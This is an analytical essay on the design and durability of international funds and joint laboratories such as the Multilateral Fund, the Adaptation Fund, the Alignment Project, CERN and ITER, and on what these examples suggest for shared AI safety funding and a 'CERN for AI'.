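The totals also overstate what donors give, because a loan at close to market rates counts in full even though the recipient has to repay it. The charity Oxfam estimated that the $83 billion reported for 2020 was worth at most $24.5 billion to the recipients. Public finance alone fell from $109.9 billion to $106.2 billion in 2024. Low-income countries received $9.6 billion that year, about 7% of the total, and the OECD notes that this was less than in 2022.

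Most of the money passes through development banks and governments' own aid agencies. The United States is still the largest shareholder in the largest of these banks, the World Bank. In June 2026, under pressure from the Trump administration, the bank dropped its overall target of devoting 45% of its financing to projects with climate benefits, although the other members wanted it. More than 100 developing countries, together with richer shareholders, persuaded the bank to keep its wider climate plan. The Green Climate Fund, by contrast, lost American money but kept its purpose.

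### How the ozone treaty got a fund

Richer countries are asked to contribute agreed shares to the Montreal Protocol's Multilateral Fund, rather than whatever they choose to give. Governments reached this arrangement in stages. By the early 1980s, scientists suspected that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), chemicals used in refrigerators and spray cans, were destroying the ozone layer, which protects life from ultraviolet radiation. Governments could not agree on limits, but in the Vienna Convention of March 1985 they promised to cooperate on research, monitor the atmosphere and exchange data. The convention did not require them to cut CFC production.

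Two months later, British scientists reported a severe seasonal loss of ozone over Antarctica. In September 1987 governments signed the Montreal Protocol, which required richer countries to halve their use of CFCs by the end of the century and gave developing countries ten more years. China and India stayed out because they expected to need millions of refrigerators and did not want to pay more for substitutes to solve a problem that others had caused.

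Richer countries responded in London in June 1990 by agreeing to a full phase-out and a fund to cover developing countries' extra costs. The George H. W. Bush administration had opposed a new fund that spring, partly because it feared setting a precedent for climate change, but it changed its mind before the meeting. China joined the protocol in 1991 and India in 1992.

Every three years the members agree on a total and divide it among the richer countries using the scale that sets contributions to the UN's own budget, which is based largely on national income. CERN divides its costs in a similar way. An executive committee with seven members from richer countries and seven from developing ones approves the projects. If a factory has to replace its equipment to make refrigerators without CFCs, the fund pays the agreed additional cost but not the cost of the whole factory.

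The protocol gave both donors and developing countries a reason to keep their promises. Members could not trade the controlled chemicals with countries outside the treaty, so a country that left would lose suppliers and customers, which is a large exit cost in the membership condition. A developing country could also report that it could not meet its phase-out dates because the promised money had not arrived, and the members could not start compliance proceedings against it while they considered the case. A donor that stopped paying would therefore weaken the limits that protected its own population.

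The fund has lasted for more than three decades. US administrations of both parties have paid into it, including Trump's first, and in 2023 the members agreed on $965 million for 2024–2026, the largest budget so far. But Russia and several other former Soviet states fell behind on their agreed shares in the 1990s, when their economies collapsed, and no court could make them pay.

Supporters of AI cooperation can take some encouragement from how governments moved from exchanging data under the Vienna Convention to pooling money in five years. But public fear after the discovery of the Antarctic ozone hole also helped, as did large chemical companies' growing expectation that they would profit from selling substitutes. AI companies have no similar reason to welcome limits on their main product.

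Negotiators could also count tonnes of CFCs and estimate the cost of converting a factory, but nobody can yet say how much research spending would make a model safe. Governments could more easily apply the method to a narrower duty. For example, if a treaty required every member to secure its hospitals against AI-assisted hacking, a fund could pay the extra cost in poorer countries, and auditors could check the work.

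### A levy on carbon credits

The Adaptation Fund, which helps developing countries cope with the effects of climate change, was supposed to raise money without drawing on national budgets. Under the Kyoto Protocol of 1997, a project that cut emissions in a developing country could earn credits, each worth one tonne of carbon dioxide. Companies and governments in richer countries could buy these credits to meet their own targets. The Adaptation Fund received 2% of most new credits, and the World Bank sold them for it. No parliament had to vote on the money, so a newly elected government could not stop it.

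The price of a credit fell from more than €20 in 2008 to less than €1 by the end of 2012. Recession had cut European industry's emissions and therefore its need for credits, while projects kept producing more of them. The European Union, the main market, also restricted which credits its companies could use from 2013. A stock of two million credits would bring in €40 million at €20 each, but €1 million at 50 cents each.

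The Adaptation Fund raised roughly $200 million from the levy in all. It then had to ask governments for voluntary contributions and set a target of $100 million by the end of 2013, which it reached only when several European countries made pledges at the Warsaw climate conference that November. It has depended mainly on such pledges since, and in recent years it has repeatedly missed its yearly target of $300 million.

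The levy had kept the fund from depending on any single donor's parliament, but demand for the credits still depended on political decisions. The Adaptation Fund will get a second chance to raise money this way, because it is due to receive 5% of the credits from a new market under the Paris Agreement. NRDC thinks this could raise a significant sum, depending on how many credits the market issues and what they sell for.

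### When the largest donor leaves

A hypothetical fund helps compare these designs. Ten donors give it £100 million a year, of which the largest gives £40 million. The largest donor then elects a government that wants to leave the fund.

If contributions are voluntary, income immediately drops to £60 million when the donor leaves. The other donors might give more, as European governments did for the Green Climate Fund, and add £10 million. Or some might use the departure as an excuse to cut their own contributions by £10 million.

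If members owe assessed contributions and must give a year's notice before leaving, the departing donor owes a final £40 million. The other members then have to divide the budget again. To keep it at £100 million, each would have to pay two-thirds more, which few finance ministries would accept. If they agree to pay 10% more, the fund has £66 million.

When a government leaves, the effect on a levy depends on who collects it. An international registry that keeps a share of every credit, as in the Adaptation Fund's design, can collect the levy without that government's help. If national tax offices collect it, the departure of a country with 40% of the sales can reduce the fund's levy income by 40%.

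| Design | Income in the year of departure | Income in the following year |
|---|---|---|
| **Voluntary contributions** | £60m | £50m to £70m |
| **Assessed contributions** | £100m, or £60m if the departing donor does not pay | £66m |
| **Levy through an international registry** | £100m | £100m, or £10m if prices fall by 90% |
| **Levy through national tax offices** | £60m | £60m |

When a member leaves, assessed contributions mainly provide time to adjust, and only if that member pays what it owes. The United States did not do so when it left the World Health Organization. The assessment formula also sets how the remaining members would split the shortfall, but they may be unwilling to cover it.

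Donors can protect a fund further by letting it spend their future contributions in advance. The vaccine alliance Gavi has used this method since 2006. Governments make legally binding pledges lasting 10 to 20 years, the World Bank sells bonds backed by those pledges, and Gavi spends the proceeds immediately. The donors' later payments repay the investors. A new government that stopped paying would be defaulting on a promise that investors had relied on, and the vaccines would already be in use. The method nearly doubled Gavi's funding in its first five years, according to the United Nations' *Innovative voluntary financing options for artificial intelligence capacity-building* (2025).

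Bonds would be better for funding a one-off purchase, such as a computing centre, than for paying salaries, because a fund that spends its income early has less left for later years.

### The Alignment Project

The main international fund for AI safety research, the Alignment Project, is far smaller than any of these. UK AISI launched it in July 2025 with just over £15 million. It funds research on alignment, which means getting AI systems to do what people intend and keeping them under human control.

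UK AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* describes the first round of grants. More than 800 applications arrived from 466 institutions in 42 countries. UK AISI chose 101 for full proposals, helped the applicants improve their plans and budgets, and had expert reviewers and a moderation board assess the proposals. Sixty projects won grants. In one, economists at Yale and MIT are studying how rules and incentives could keep an AI system's behaviour in line with its users' wishes. In another, the non-profit LawZero is building a system in which one part proposes hypotheses and another checks them.

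By then new partners had raised the total to £27 million. The partners include the Canadian and Australian governments' AI safety institutes, several charities, and companies such as Amazon Web Services, Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI. Most grants are between £50,000 and £1 million. Some researchers also receive computing credits, which matter because few universities can afford to run large experiments.

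If pooling is defined as shared control, the Alignment Project is a British-run programme with partners rather than a pooled fund. OpenAI's *Advancing independent research on AI alignment* explains that the company's $7.5 million, about a fifth of the total, pays for more projects without influencing how UK AISI chooses them. This protects researchers from a company with a strong interest in their results, but it also leaves a large contributor with no say over the money. The published accounts describe no joint board through which Canada or Australia could overrule UK AISI.

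British control let the project move quickly. UK AISI announced its first 60 grants within a year of the launch, less time than the Green Climate Fund needed to prepare for its pledging conference. But British control also meant that Britain could stop quickly. UK AISI had said that applications for a second round would open in the summer. Although no government had changed and no partner had publicly withdrawn, UK AISI now says on the programme's website, *The Alignment Project*, that it is unlikely to run a similar programme in 2026. It expects to offer other academic grants.

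Researchers who already have grants can keep working, and anyone can use what they publish. The results may therefore outlast the fund.

### A larger private grant

Private donors can now spend much more on alignment than the Alignment Project did. In July 2026, Resolution, a new non-profit research group, announced $160 million from the philanthropy Coefficient Giving, more than four times the Alignment Project's first round of about $36 million.

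Resolution's *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving* reports that Resolution will receive a base of $108 million and up to $52 million more, depending on how well it recruits and how much computing it needs. The process took six weeks from first conversation to confirmation. Coefficient Giving's chief executive called the grant the organisation's largest for technical AI safety, according to Pirate Wires' *Resolution lands $160M commitment* (2026).

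The private grant doesn't depend on parliaments or elections, but it does depend on a single donor, and Resolution says it wants to raise money from others later. The Alignment Project spread its smaller sum across 60 groups, so one failure would matter less. Resolution can buy computing power and pay salaries well above those at universities, which suits research that needs a large team in one place.

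It also competes with governments for staff. Built In Charlotte's company profile, *Resolution*, says the founders included researchers from UK AISI's alignment team. A common fund would have to be very large to outbid such donors. Governments have a stronger case for funding work that private groups cannot easily do, such as research involving classified information, or that donors may neglect, such as testing models in less widely spoken languages.

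### The proposed UN fund for AI

The UN has proposed a much larger fund, but mainly to help poorer countries use and develop AI. A UN advisory board recommended it in September 2024, and governments asked Secretary-General António Guterres for financing options. His July 2025 report suggested starting with $1 billion to $3 billion. The money would help the least equipped countries acquire basic computing, data, skills and a national AI strategy over two to four years.

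The fund would be pooled. Donors, UN agencies and representatives of the recipients would sit on a steering committee, and independent experts would assess proposals. Contributions would still be voluntary, so a donor could stop at any of the early steps that have caused problems for the Green Climate Fund.

| Source of money | Who controls it | Pooled? |
|---|---|---|
| **Green Climate Fund** | A board of 24 from richer and poorer countries | Yes |
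| **Multilateral Fund** | A committee of 14 from richer and developing countries | Yes |
| **Alignment Project** | UK AISI | No, a British programme with partners |
| **Resolution grant** | Coefficient Giving, then Resolution | No, a private grant |
| **Proposed UN fund for AI** | A steering committee of donors, UN agencies and others | Yes, if governments create it |

Guterres also suggested that large technology companies donate between 0.01% and 0.05% of the value of certain transactions. Raising $1 billion would take $2 trillion of transactions at the higher rate and $10 trillion at the lower. He compared the idea to a charge on airline tickets that has raised over $2.5 billion for global health since 2006. But companies could choose whether to take part, so the contribution would work more like a pledge than a tax. A compulsory levy on frontier AI companies would need American consent,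 since most of them are in the United States.

Safety would be a secondary benefit of the fund. The fund could train officials who write rules for AI. A country with its own computing power and specialists would also be better able to join an international test or investigate an attack on its hospitals. The fund could also give poorer countries something in return for sharing their records of such attacks, but the proposal does not set money aside for research on making frontier models safe.

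Progress on the fund has been slow. In February 2026 Guterres told the AI summit in New Delhi that the target was $3 billion, which he called "less than one per cent of the annual revenue of a single tech company" (UN News, 2026). In July he said in Shanghai that he would soon present recommendations for the fund (Global Issues, *Guterres*, 2026). No launch or pledge has followed. His term ends on 31 December 2026, so the next secretary-general will have to persuade governments to pay for it.

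## Joint laboratories: CERN and ITER

A joint laboratory, unlike a common fund, has a site, machines and permanent staff, which a departing member cannot take with it. CERN, near Geneva, has built and run particle accelerators since the 1950s. ITER, in southern France, is an unfinished reactor meant to test whether nuclear fusion could supply energy. Both have survived many changes of government and a war between states that worked with them. But ITER is 18 years behind the schedule its members announced when they signed its treaty.

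### How twelve governments founded CERN

After the Second World War, many of Europe's best physicists left for the United States, where laboratories had accelerators that no European country could easily afford. In December 1949 Louis de Broglie, a French Nobel laureate, proposed a shared European laboratory in a message to a conference in Lausanne. The following June, the American physicist Isidor Rabi persuaded UNESCO's general conference in Florence to support regional laboratories. Eleven governments agreed in Geneva in February 1952 to set up a council to plan the European laboratory, and twelve approved the final convention in Paris on 1 July 1953. Kowarski's *An account of the origin and beginnings of CERN* reprints the main text from each stage.

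The governments committed gradually. The 1952 agreement covered only planning, and Britain did not sign it because it was unsure it needed a shared machine. British scientists helped with the plans anyway, and Britain later became the first country to ratify the convention. Overheid.nl, the Dutch government's legal database, lists the other founders as Belgium, Denmark, France, Greece, Italy, the Netherlands, Norway, Sweden, Switzerland, West Germany and Yugoslavia.

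The most obvious reason to join CERN was cost. Hoos and Irgens, who lead a confederation of European AI laboratories and want a body like CERN for their field, add that no European country alone could rival the United States or the Soviet Union. CERN also gave West Germany a respectable way back into nuclear science eight years after the war.

American motives are less certain. Seifert argues in an essay on CERN's origins that the US government wanted to tie West Germany to its neighbours and slow the spread of nuclear weapons, since a laboratory without test reactors would keep Europe's physicists busy with harmless work. He calls his essay a patchwork of inferences. Rabi may have had a simpler reason, which was the cost of the equipment. He had helped found Brookhaven, a laboratory near New York that nine universities set up together because none could pay for its machines alone.

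### The rules of the convention

CERN's *Convention for the Establishment of a European Organization for Nuclear Research* (1953) confines the laboratory to research "of a pure scientific and fundamental character". CERN may not do military work, and it must publish its results or otherwise make them generally available. Members agree to help with exchanges of people and technical information but may withhold anything they consider sensitive for their security.

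Each member has one vote on CERN's council, whatever it pays, so Germany, which provides about a fifth of the members' contributions, has the same vote as Estonia. The council adopts the budget by a two-thirds majority of the members voting, so one government cannot block it, and an outvoted member still owes its share. A member loses its vote if it owes more than its total contributions for the current year and the year before. The council can expel a member that fails to meet its obligations if two-thirds of all members vote to do so.

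Members contribute according to their national income, averaged over three years, and the council revises the scale every three years. It can cap any member's share and make allowances for special circumstances, such as low income per person.

CERN's convention barred members from withdrawing during its first seven years. Since then, any member has been able to leave by giving written notice, which takes effect at the end of the following financial year. A government that gave notice in March 2027 would keep paying until 31 December 2028, which leaves plenty of time for it to reconsider or be voted out.

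Two further rules discourage countries from leaving or joining late. If CERN dissolves, only the states that are still members share its remaining assets, so a country that has left loses its claim on everything it helped to build. A country that joins late must make a special payment towards equipment the others have already bought, which discourages governments from waiting until the machine is ready.

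The convention also lets members opt out of a particular programme without leaving the laboratory. Britain did this in 1968, when it refused to join a large new accelerator. It joined two years later, after CERN's designers found a cheaper way to build the machine beside the existing ones. Without that option, Britain might have had to choose between paying for a project it did not want and leaving CERN.

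### Who left CERN, and who nearly did

Yugoslavia left CERN in 1961, mainly because of the cost. Spain joined that year but withdrew in 1969 because the Franco government found the contribution too high for a country with few particle physicists. It rejoined in 1983, when it had more of them and a democratic government that wanted closer ties with the rest of Europe.

CERN survived the loss of a founder, although organisations in von Borzyskowski and Vabulas's sample that lost one were much more likely to cease to exist. But neither Yugoslavia nor Spain paid a large share of the budget or supplied anything the other members could not replace, and Germany, France and Britain have never left.

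Austria came close to leaving CERN in 2009. On 7 May its science minister, Johannes Hahn, announced the withdrawal because membership cost about €20 million a year, roughly 70% of what Austria spent on international research memberships. Physicists protested, tens of thousands of people signed a petition, and Chancellor Werner Faymann overruled Hahn eleven days later. Austria contributed about 2.2% of CERN's budget, so the other members could have made up the loss by each paying about 2.2% more. The campaign to keep Austria in was therefore probably due more to Austrian physicists than to any danger to CERN.

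Larger members have found bargaining more useful. In the mid-1980s Britain considered leaving and demanded savings, and an outside review of CERN's management followed. In 1996 Germany, which was paying for reunification, pressed for lower contributions. That year the council cut CERN's budget and decided to build the Large Hadron Collider (LHC), the laboratory's biggest machine, in a single stage. CERN later had to borrow to finish it. Members had equal votes, but Germany had more influence than Estonia because everyone knew how much CERN would lose if Germany left.

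### Russia's departure from CERN

Russia was an observer at CERN, never a member. Its institutes took part under a cooperation agreement that came up for renewal every five years, and they supplied detector parts, money and several hundred scientists.

Two weeks after Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, the council suspended Russia's observer status and stopped new cooperation. It let the existing agreement run out on 30 November 2024 instead of cancelling it. A similar agreement with Belarus had ended in June. About 500 people who worked for Russian institutes lost their access, and CERN had to replace a Russian contribution of about 40 million Swiss francs to the LHC's next upgrade.

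The council still let Russian citizens stay if they worked for institutes in other countries, and some changed employer to do so. It also kept CERN's agreement with the Joint Institute for Nuclear Research in Dubna, near Moscow, over Ukraine's objections. Socialist states set up the institute in 1956 as their counterpart to CERN. It is an international organisation, but Russia hosts it and pays most of its budget. Poland, the Czech Republic and Ukraine left the institute after Russia invaded Ukraine, despite the treaty and shared site.

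The slow departure gave experimenters more than two years to train replacements and take over Russian equipment. Even so, members of the large LHC experiments submitted no papers to journals for about a year because they could not agree on how to list Russian institutes among the authors. They still posted the papers online.

### How ITER's members pay in parts

ITER started during the Cold War, when Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev endorsed joint work on fusion at their 1985 meeting in Geneva. American, Soviet, European and Japanese engineers then began designing a reactor. ITER's seven members today are the European Union, China, India, Japan, Russia, South Korea and the United States.

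ITER is a tokamak, a ring-shaped chamber in which magnets hold a gas so hot that its atoms fuse. It will not generate electricity, but it should produce 500 megawatts of heat from 50 megawatts of heating, for at least 400 seconds at a time.

The European Union bears five elevenths of ITER's cost (about 45%) and each of the other members bears one eleventh (about 9%), according to slides from the ICTP-IAEA Fusion Energy School (2026). Nuclear Engineering International, a trade magazine, reports that members contribute mainly in kind, by supplying components, systems and buildings instead of money.

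ITER's central organisation, which had 1,091 staff in March 2026, specifies the parts that members supply. Each member has a domestic agency that hires companies to make its parts. The companies ship them to France, where the central staff check and assemble them. The member receives credit for a value that all the members agreed beforehand, so if a part costs more than that, the member's government pays the difference.

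Ministers like the arrangement because they can spend the science budget in factories in their own countries. Every member also learns to make things that are difficult to manufacture. Under the treaty, a member that develops a new technique must license it to the others without charge for publicly funded fusion research, though companies can keep some of their older trade secrets.

The *Agreement on the Establishment of the ITER International Fusion Energy Organization* (2006), published in the Official Journal of the European Union, differs from CERN's treaty in several ways.

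| | CERN | ITER |
|---|---|---|
| **Votes** | One for each member | Weighted by contribution, with unanimity for the total budget, the cost shares and the choice of director-general |
| **Payment** | Mostly cash, in proportion to national income | Mostly parts, in fixed shares |
| **Earliest withdrawal** | After seven years | After ten years, and never for the host, Europe |
| **What a leaver still owes** | Dues until the end of the following year | Its whole share of construction, and a share of decommissioning if it leaves during operation |
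| **Expulsion** | By two-thirds of all members | No provision |
| **Military use** | No military work | Peaceful use only of anything made or received under the treaty |
| **Disputes** | International Court of Justice, if the members cannot settle them | Talks and mediation, with arbitration only if both sides agree |

The withdrawal clause changes the membership condition by reducing what a member saves if it leaves. Suppose, with invented figures, that a member still owes parts worth €500 million and €200 million towards running costs. If it leaves and honours the treaty, it saves only the €200 million and still spends €500 million on a reactor it will not help to run. But the treaty gives no court the power to make it deliver the parts, so the deterrent depends on the government's concern for its reputation.

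### The United States leaves and comes back

By 1998 the engineers had a complete design for a machine estimated to cost roughly $10 billion. Congress refused to go on paying, and the United States withdrew over the following year. It had no treaty duty to build anything, and few American companies had contracts to lose. Europe, Japan and Russia carried on and redesigned the machine to cost about half as much.

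President George W. Bush brought the United States back into ITER in early 2003. China joined at about the same time, followed by South Korea and India. The Americans had missed about four years of design work that others had paid for, but they returned as full partners with the same one-eleventh share as Russia, which had stayed. They lost some influence over the design and very little else. As in the worked example, leaving was easy before the laboratory was built.

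The ITER treaty took effect in October 2007. Two months later, Congress cut that year's American contribution to about $11 million, from the $160 million the administration had requested. Lawmakers were trying to finish an overdue budget, and ITER was easy to cut. The other members could only complain. Congress provided $124 million the following year. In the mid-2010s, Senate committees proposed ending the contribution several times, but the House insisted on keeping it each time.

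The United States never formally withdrew from ITER after 2007. A parliament can damage a binding project for a year or two without breaking up the membership, and a late part from one member can delay the other six. But ITER's design also limited the harm, because the American factories and laboratories that made the parts had representatives in Congress who wanted the work to continue.

### Why Russia stayed in ITER

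The European Union excluded Russia from its main research programmes after the invasion of Ukraine, but it is still building ITER with Russia. A Russian magnet coil nine metres across left St Petersburg by ship in November 2022 and reached the site the following February. All seven members, including Russia and the United States, attended the council in June 2026 (ITER, 2026).

ITER's rules partly explain why Russia is still a member. Andersen (2026), in *Därför fortsätter samarbetet mellan ryska och europeiska forskare*, points out that a country can leave ITER voluntarily but the others cannot expel it. Every member, including Russia, would have to approve a change to the treaty, and China and India would have been unlikely to support one.

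The other members also needed the parts. *俄库尔恰托夫研究所所长：俄方代表将在ITER管理机构中担任多职位* (2026), from the Russian state news agency Sputnik, says that Russia is responsible for 25 systems and that more than 50 of its institutes and companies have worked on them. It describes a domestic superconductor industry as Russia's greatest gain from the project. Moscow has an interest in presenting itself as reliable and useful, but the coil did arrive, and a replacement from elsewhere would have taken years.

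CERN and ITER therefore treated Russia differently during the war in Ukraine. At CERN, Russia had a renewable agreement that the members could let expire, and most of those members were imposing sanctions on it. At ITER, Russia was a permanent member, was making parts that nobody else was making, and had two large partners that had not joined the sanctions. Because there are only two cases and they differ in so many ways, nobody can say how much the pooled design alone contributed to the outcome.

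ITER's ties with Russia have since grown closer. Andersen reports that ITER signed an agreement with Russia's Kurchatov Institute in June 2026 to exchange information and cooperate on research and training, and that the Russian science minister visited the site in July with a large delegation. According to Sputnik, the institute's director told a conference in December that Russians would take several management posts at ITER.

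Some members of the European Parliament have asked whether the EU plans to end its dependence on Russia in ITER. Euronews' *Europe has cut ties with Russia* (2026) describes a dilemma for Brussels, because fusion has become a strategic priority but ITER still relies on Russian expertise. The treaty protected the project from a dispute between members, but it also prevents the other members from acting when their view of a partner seriously changes.

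### The price of building a reactor together

ITER is years behind its original schedule. When the seven members signed the treaty in November 2006, they expected to spend €5 billion on construction over ten years and start the reactor in 2016, according to CORDIS's *ITER parties sign agreement*. World Nuclear News' *Europe delivers final ITER vacuum vessel sector* (2026) gives 2018 as the original target for first plasma, the hot gas in which fusion takes place.

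| Plan | Start of operation | Fusion with deuterium and tritium, the intended fuel |
|---|---|---|
| **2006** | 2016 | No date in the announcement |
| **2016** | 2025, as a brief test at low energy | 2035 |
| **2024** | 2034, with a more complete machine | 2039 |

The nine-year slip between the last two plans overstates the delay. ITER's *Press Conference Summary* (2024) explains that the 2025 test would have had little scientific value because important parts would have been missing. Under the new plan, the magnets reach full energy in 2036, three years later than previously planned, and work with the intended fuel starts four years later. Even so, the main experiment is now due 33 years after the signing.

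The 2024 plan added about €5 billion to ITER's cost, according to Science|Business' *ITER fusion project confirms more delays and €5B cost overrun* (2024). Director-General Pietro Barabaschi said there was "no cheering" when the members heard the plan, but that their support remained very strong.

Nobody knows ITER's total cost. *ITER's new project baseline*, from the Polish fusion institute IFPiLM, attributes this to in-kind contributions, because each government pays its own companies and is not required to add its costs to a shared total. Europe's figures are the most open. In 2010 the EU expected to pay about €6.6 billion for construction, in 2008 prices, and Agence Europe's *ITER nuclear fusion project could suffer further delays and cost overruns* reports a later estimate of €12 billion in the same prices. According to Feore's *Brussels bets on fusion power* (2026), the EU's auditors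 put the European contribution at €25.8 billion in October 2025, €4.2 billion more than the previous estimate.

If the other members' costs were in proportion to Europe's, the whole project would cost about €57 billion (25.8 × 11 ÷ 5). This is a rough estimate, since wages differ and Europe pays for most of the buildings. But in 2018 the US Department of Energy reached a similar figure, $65 billion, by assuming American costs throughout. ITER's managers rejected that figure and stood by an estimate of around $22 billion.

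### How much of the delay comes from the design?

The vacuum vessel, the steel chamber at the centre of the reactor, shows how in-kind work can slow a project. It has nine wedge-shaped sectors, each more than 14 metres high and 440 tonnes in weight, which must fit together to within a few millimetres. A single manufacturer could have learned from the first sector and built the rest faster. The original plan gave Europe seven sectors and South Korea two, so both had to learn how to build them. In 2016 the members moved two of Europe's sectors to South Korea.

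South Korea delivered its fourth sector in November 2024. World Nuclear News reports that Europe's fifth and last sector arrived in October 2026, 16 years after manufacturing began. Two countries also made the largest magnets, and six of the seven members made the superconducting cable for them. The members duplicated work deliberately because each wanted its own industry to acquire the skill.

Errors are harder to correct when a partner is responsible for the part. ITER's director-general is responsible for the whole machine but cannot dismiss a contractor that works for a member's domestic agency. The edges of some early vessel sectors did not match the specification closely enough for welding, and cooling pipes on the heat shields had begun to crack. In 2023 engineers had to lift a finished section back out of the reactor pit for repair.

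ITER also had problems that more money would not have solved. Its managers blame the pandemic, overly optimistic planning and the difficulty of making parts that nobody had made before. Becoulet's presentation on the project also lists late deliveries and trouble with the regulator. The French nuclear authority stopped part of the assembly, partly because of concerns about radiation on the site.

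CERN's record partly supports the case for central control. It used members' money to place its own contracts, and its first large accelerator was running in 1959, five years after the convention took effect. But the LHC, which is closer to ITER in difficulty, started in 2008, three years later than the council had planned. Universities and institutes in dozens of countries also built the LHC's detectors in pieces, much as ITER's members are building ITER, and the detectors worked. In-kind contributions seem to cause the most trouble when large parts have to fit exactly, designers have to deal with factories through national agencies, and the first attempt has to succeed.

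### Both laboratories in 2026

At the end of 2025, ITER's council said the project was slightly ahead of its new schedule and had spent less than expected (ITER, 2025). Engineers installed the sixth of nine reactor modules in July 2026, almost six months early, according to World Nuclear News' *In pictures* (2026). The seventh followed on 25 and 26 November, and the last two should be in place by the middle of 2027, according to Voltgrid News' *ITER Installs 7th of 9 Tokamak Modules in 1,400-Tonne Lift* (2026). However, ITER reset its schedule only in 2024, so it should be able to keep to it in 2026, and the welding and testing still lie ahead.

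The ITER treaty lasts 35 years, until 2042, and the council can extend it by at most ten, to 2052. But the EU's auditors say the project's end has moved from 2042 to 2059, according to Science|Business' *Changes in the scope and milestones for ITER*. To finish the work, all seven members would have to ratify an amendment to the treaty. They must decide on the ordinary extension by 2036, two years after research is due to start. The United States, Russia and China will each have a veto, and any of them could ask for something in return for agreeing.

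CERN has had 25 member states since Slovenia joined in 2025. The LHC is scheduled to shut down from mid-2026 until 2030 for an upgrade. The next decision is whether to build a successor in a 91-kilometre tunnel for around 15 billion Swiss francs. A German official said in 2024 that Germany could not afford to pay more for it. In December 2025 private donors pledged about €860 million towards the project, which complicates Hoos and Irgens's claim that CERN owes its independence partly to purely public funding. CERN's convention permits gifts as long as their conditions do not conflict with the laboratory's purposes.

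Members' dues keep the present laboratory running, but no treaty obliges them to pay for a much larger one. CERN's physicists have to persuade governments again every few decades, and the laboratory is most vulnerable to a change in political support at those times.

### Would the same things hold an AI laboratory together?

Heavy past spending does not always keep governments in such projects, though people often say it does. The United States left ITER after helping to pay for years of design, and in 1993 Congress cancelled a giant collider in Texas after spending about $2 billion on it. American physicists then turned to the LHC, and their government contributed $531 million in equipment and money.

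The use a member can still get from the machine matters more. CERN's 1959 accelerator still feeds the LHC, so a member that left in 1970 would have given up more than half a century of use. Advanced AI chips lose much of their value within about five years, so members of a joint computing centre would have good reason to stay until the hardware became outdated, but much less after that.

The treaties slowed departures, settled who owed what and, in ITER's case, kept Russia in the project. They did not stop Yugoslavia or Spain from leaving CERN, or Congress from withholding money from ITER. Governments could write similar treaties for AI, but they would probably want to add an expulsion clause, which the ITER agreement lacks. A partner that turned hostile could learn far more from an AI laboratory's unpublished work than Russia can from a fusion reactor whose results all seven members share.

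An earlier European project gave its members contracts at home, which clearly matter to ministers, but it still failed. In the 1960s the European Launcher Development Organisation divided the work of building a rocket among its members. Britain built the first stage, France the second, West Germany the third and Italy the test satellite. The British stage usually worked, but the rocket never put a satellite into orbit. Britain lost interest, and by 1975 the remaining work had passed to the new European Space Agency.

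An AI facility would have less work of this kind to divide among its members. Most of the money would go on chips designed by an American company such as Nvidia and made in Taiwanese factories. The laboratory would therefore depend on American export licences, which no convention among the other members could guarantee. Members could still supply buildings, electricity, cooling equipment and software, which would create some local support. A data centre made from standard parts should also be much easier to assemble than a tokamak.

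Scientists have been CERN's most effective defenders. More than 10,000 researchers use the laboratory while keeping jobs at home, so almost every member country has professors who would lose their experiments if it left. Their influence helps explain why Spain, which had few such researchers, left in 1969, while Austria, which had many, dropped its plan to leave in 2009. It is hard to explain the difference without them. University researchers who cannot afford to run large AI experiments might defend a shared centre just as strongly. But many leading AI researchers work for companies that have their own computers, so they would have much less to lose.

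The hardest condition for an AI laboratory to meet is that its research be far from commercial and military use. Nobody can sell a Higgs boson, the particle that CERN's physicists discovered in 2012, or make a weapon with one. CERN's members therefore hardly considered whether others would gain more than they did, and CERN could publish everything. Fusion once seemed almost as far from practical use. Now private companies promise commercial power by 2040, though Barabaschi is very sceptical, and on 2 December 2026 the European Commission set out a strategy to have rules and finance ready by 2034 for the first commercial plants. Feore calls the strategy a bet on turning decades of public research into an industrial advantage. European worries about Russia's place in ITER have grown at the same time, as one would expect if commercial value makes partners less willing to share.

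A frontier model has commercial and military uses as soon as its developers finish it. A joint AI laboratory could keep some distance from those uses by leaving others to build such models and working on how to measure them, or on equipment that lets rivals check each other's claims. It could publish most of that work, as CERN does. If it also studied how models help people build weapons, its members would have to keep some results secret and agree on who may see them. CERN's founders avoided this problem by choosing a subject with no valuable secrets.

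## Shared computing and joint AI laboratories

CERN's success has inspired many proposals for a joint AI laboratory, but their backers disagree about what the laboratory should do. The Simon Institute, a think tank in Geneva, catalogued 14 prominent proposals and three existing projects that have used the label "CERN for AI". Some people mean a publicly funded laboratory that would mostly study how to make AI safe and trustworthy, as an alternative to the commercial laboratories. Others mean an institute that tests models, a way to secure computing power for Europe, or a joint project to build frontier models.

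| Purpose | What the laboratory would need most | Who could stop it |
|---|---|---|
| **Safety research** | Good researchers, some compute and models to study | Members that lose interest |
| **Model testing** | Access to models before their release | AI companies and their home governments |
| **European competitiveness** | A great deal of compute, engineers and business customers | Members that think others benefit more |
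| **Building frontier models together** | The largest computing clusters and the leading companies' staff | The United States, China and the companies |

A government may join a laboratory for one of these purposes and find that it serves another. If one government wants new companies and another wants safer models, they can agree on a name and a site and then disagree over the first research budget. A newly elected government in a member country could also keep its place in the laboratory but push it from safety towards industry, much as the Trump administration gave CAISI a new mandate.

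Chatham House examined the idea of a joint AI safety laboratory around the time of the 2024 AI summit in Seoul. Such a laboratory would be better protected from political pressure than a national one because it would have direct contributions from governments and the legal status of an international organisation. It could also produce datasets for finding harmful bias and other things that companies have little reason to pay for. But it would have to ask companies for their best models, and its researchers would work further from the engineers who build them. Companies might also refuse to hand over copies because these are easier to steal.

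These problems are smaller for some kinds of research. Scientists who study how models work internally may not need the newest ones, and they can download open-weight models that are only months behind the frontier. A safety research laboratory could therefore keep working if the United States cut off access, even though a testing laboratory would have to stop.

### The Centre for Future Generations plan

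Petropoulos, Pataki and colleagues wrote *Building CERN for AI* (2025) for the Centre for Future Generations, a Brussels think tank. The paper proposes a laboratory designed to serve both safety research and European competitiveness. The centre estimates that the laboratory would need €30–35 billion over its first three years.

The laboratory would study how general-purpose models work and how to make them reliable, then build the most promising approaches into large systems. It would also develop applications for public problems and work on hardware.

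Some of this research would follow the model of ARPA, the American defence agency that created the forerunner of the internet. Programme directors would have wide freedom to fund and coordinate teams at universities and companies. The laboratory's own staff would do the work that needs tight security or constant contact between researchers. Programmes with different security requirements could therefore run side by side, so a university team would not face the same restrictions as staff who handle a powerful model's weights. Petropoulos and colleagues want security to increase as the models become more capable.

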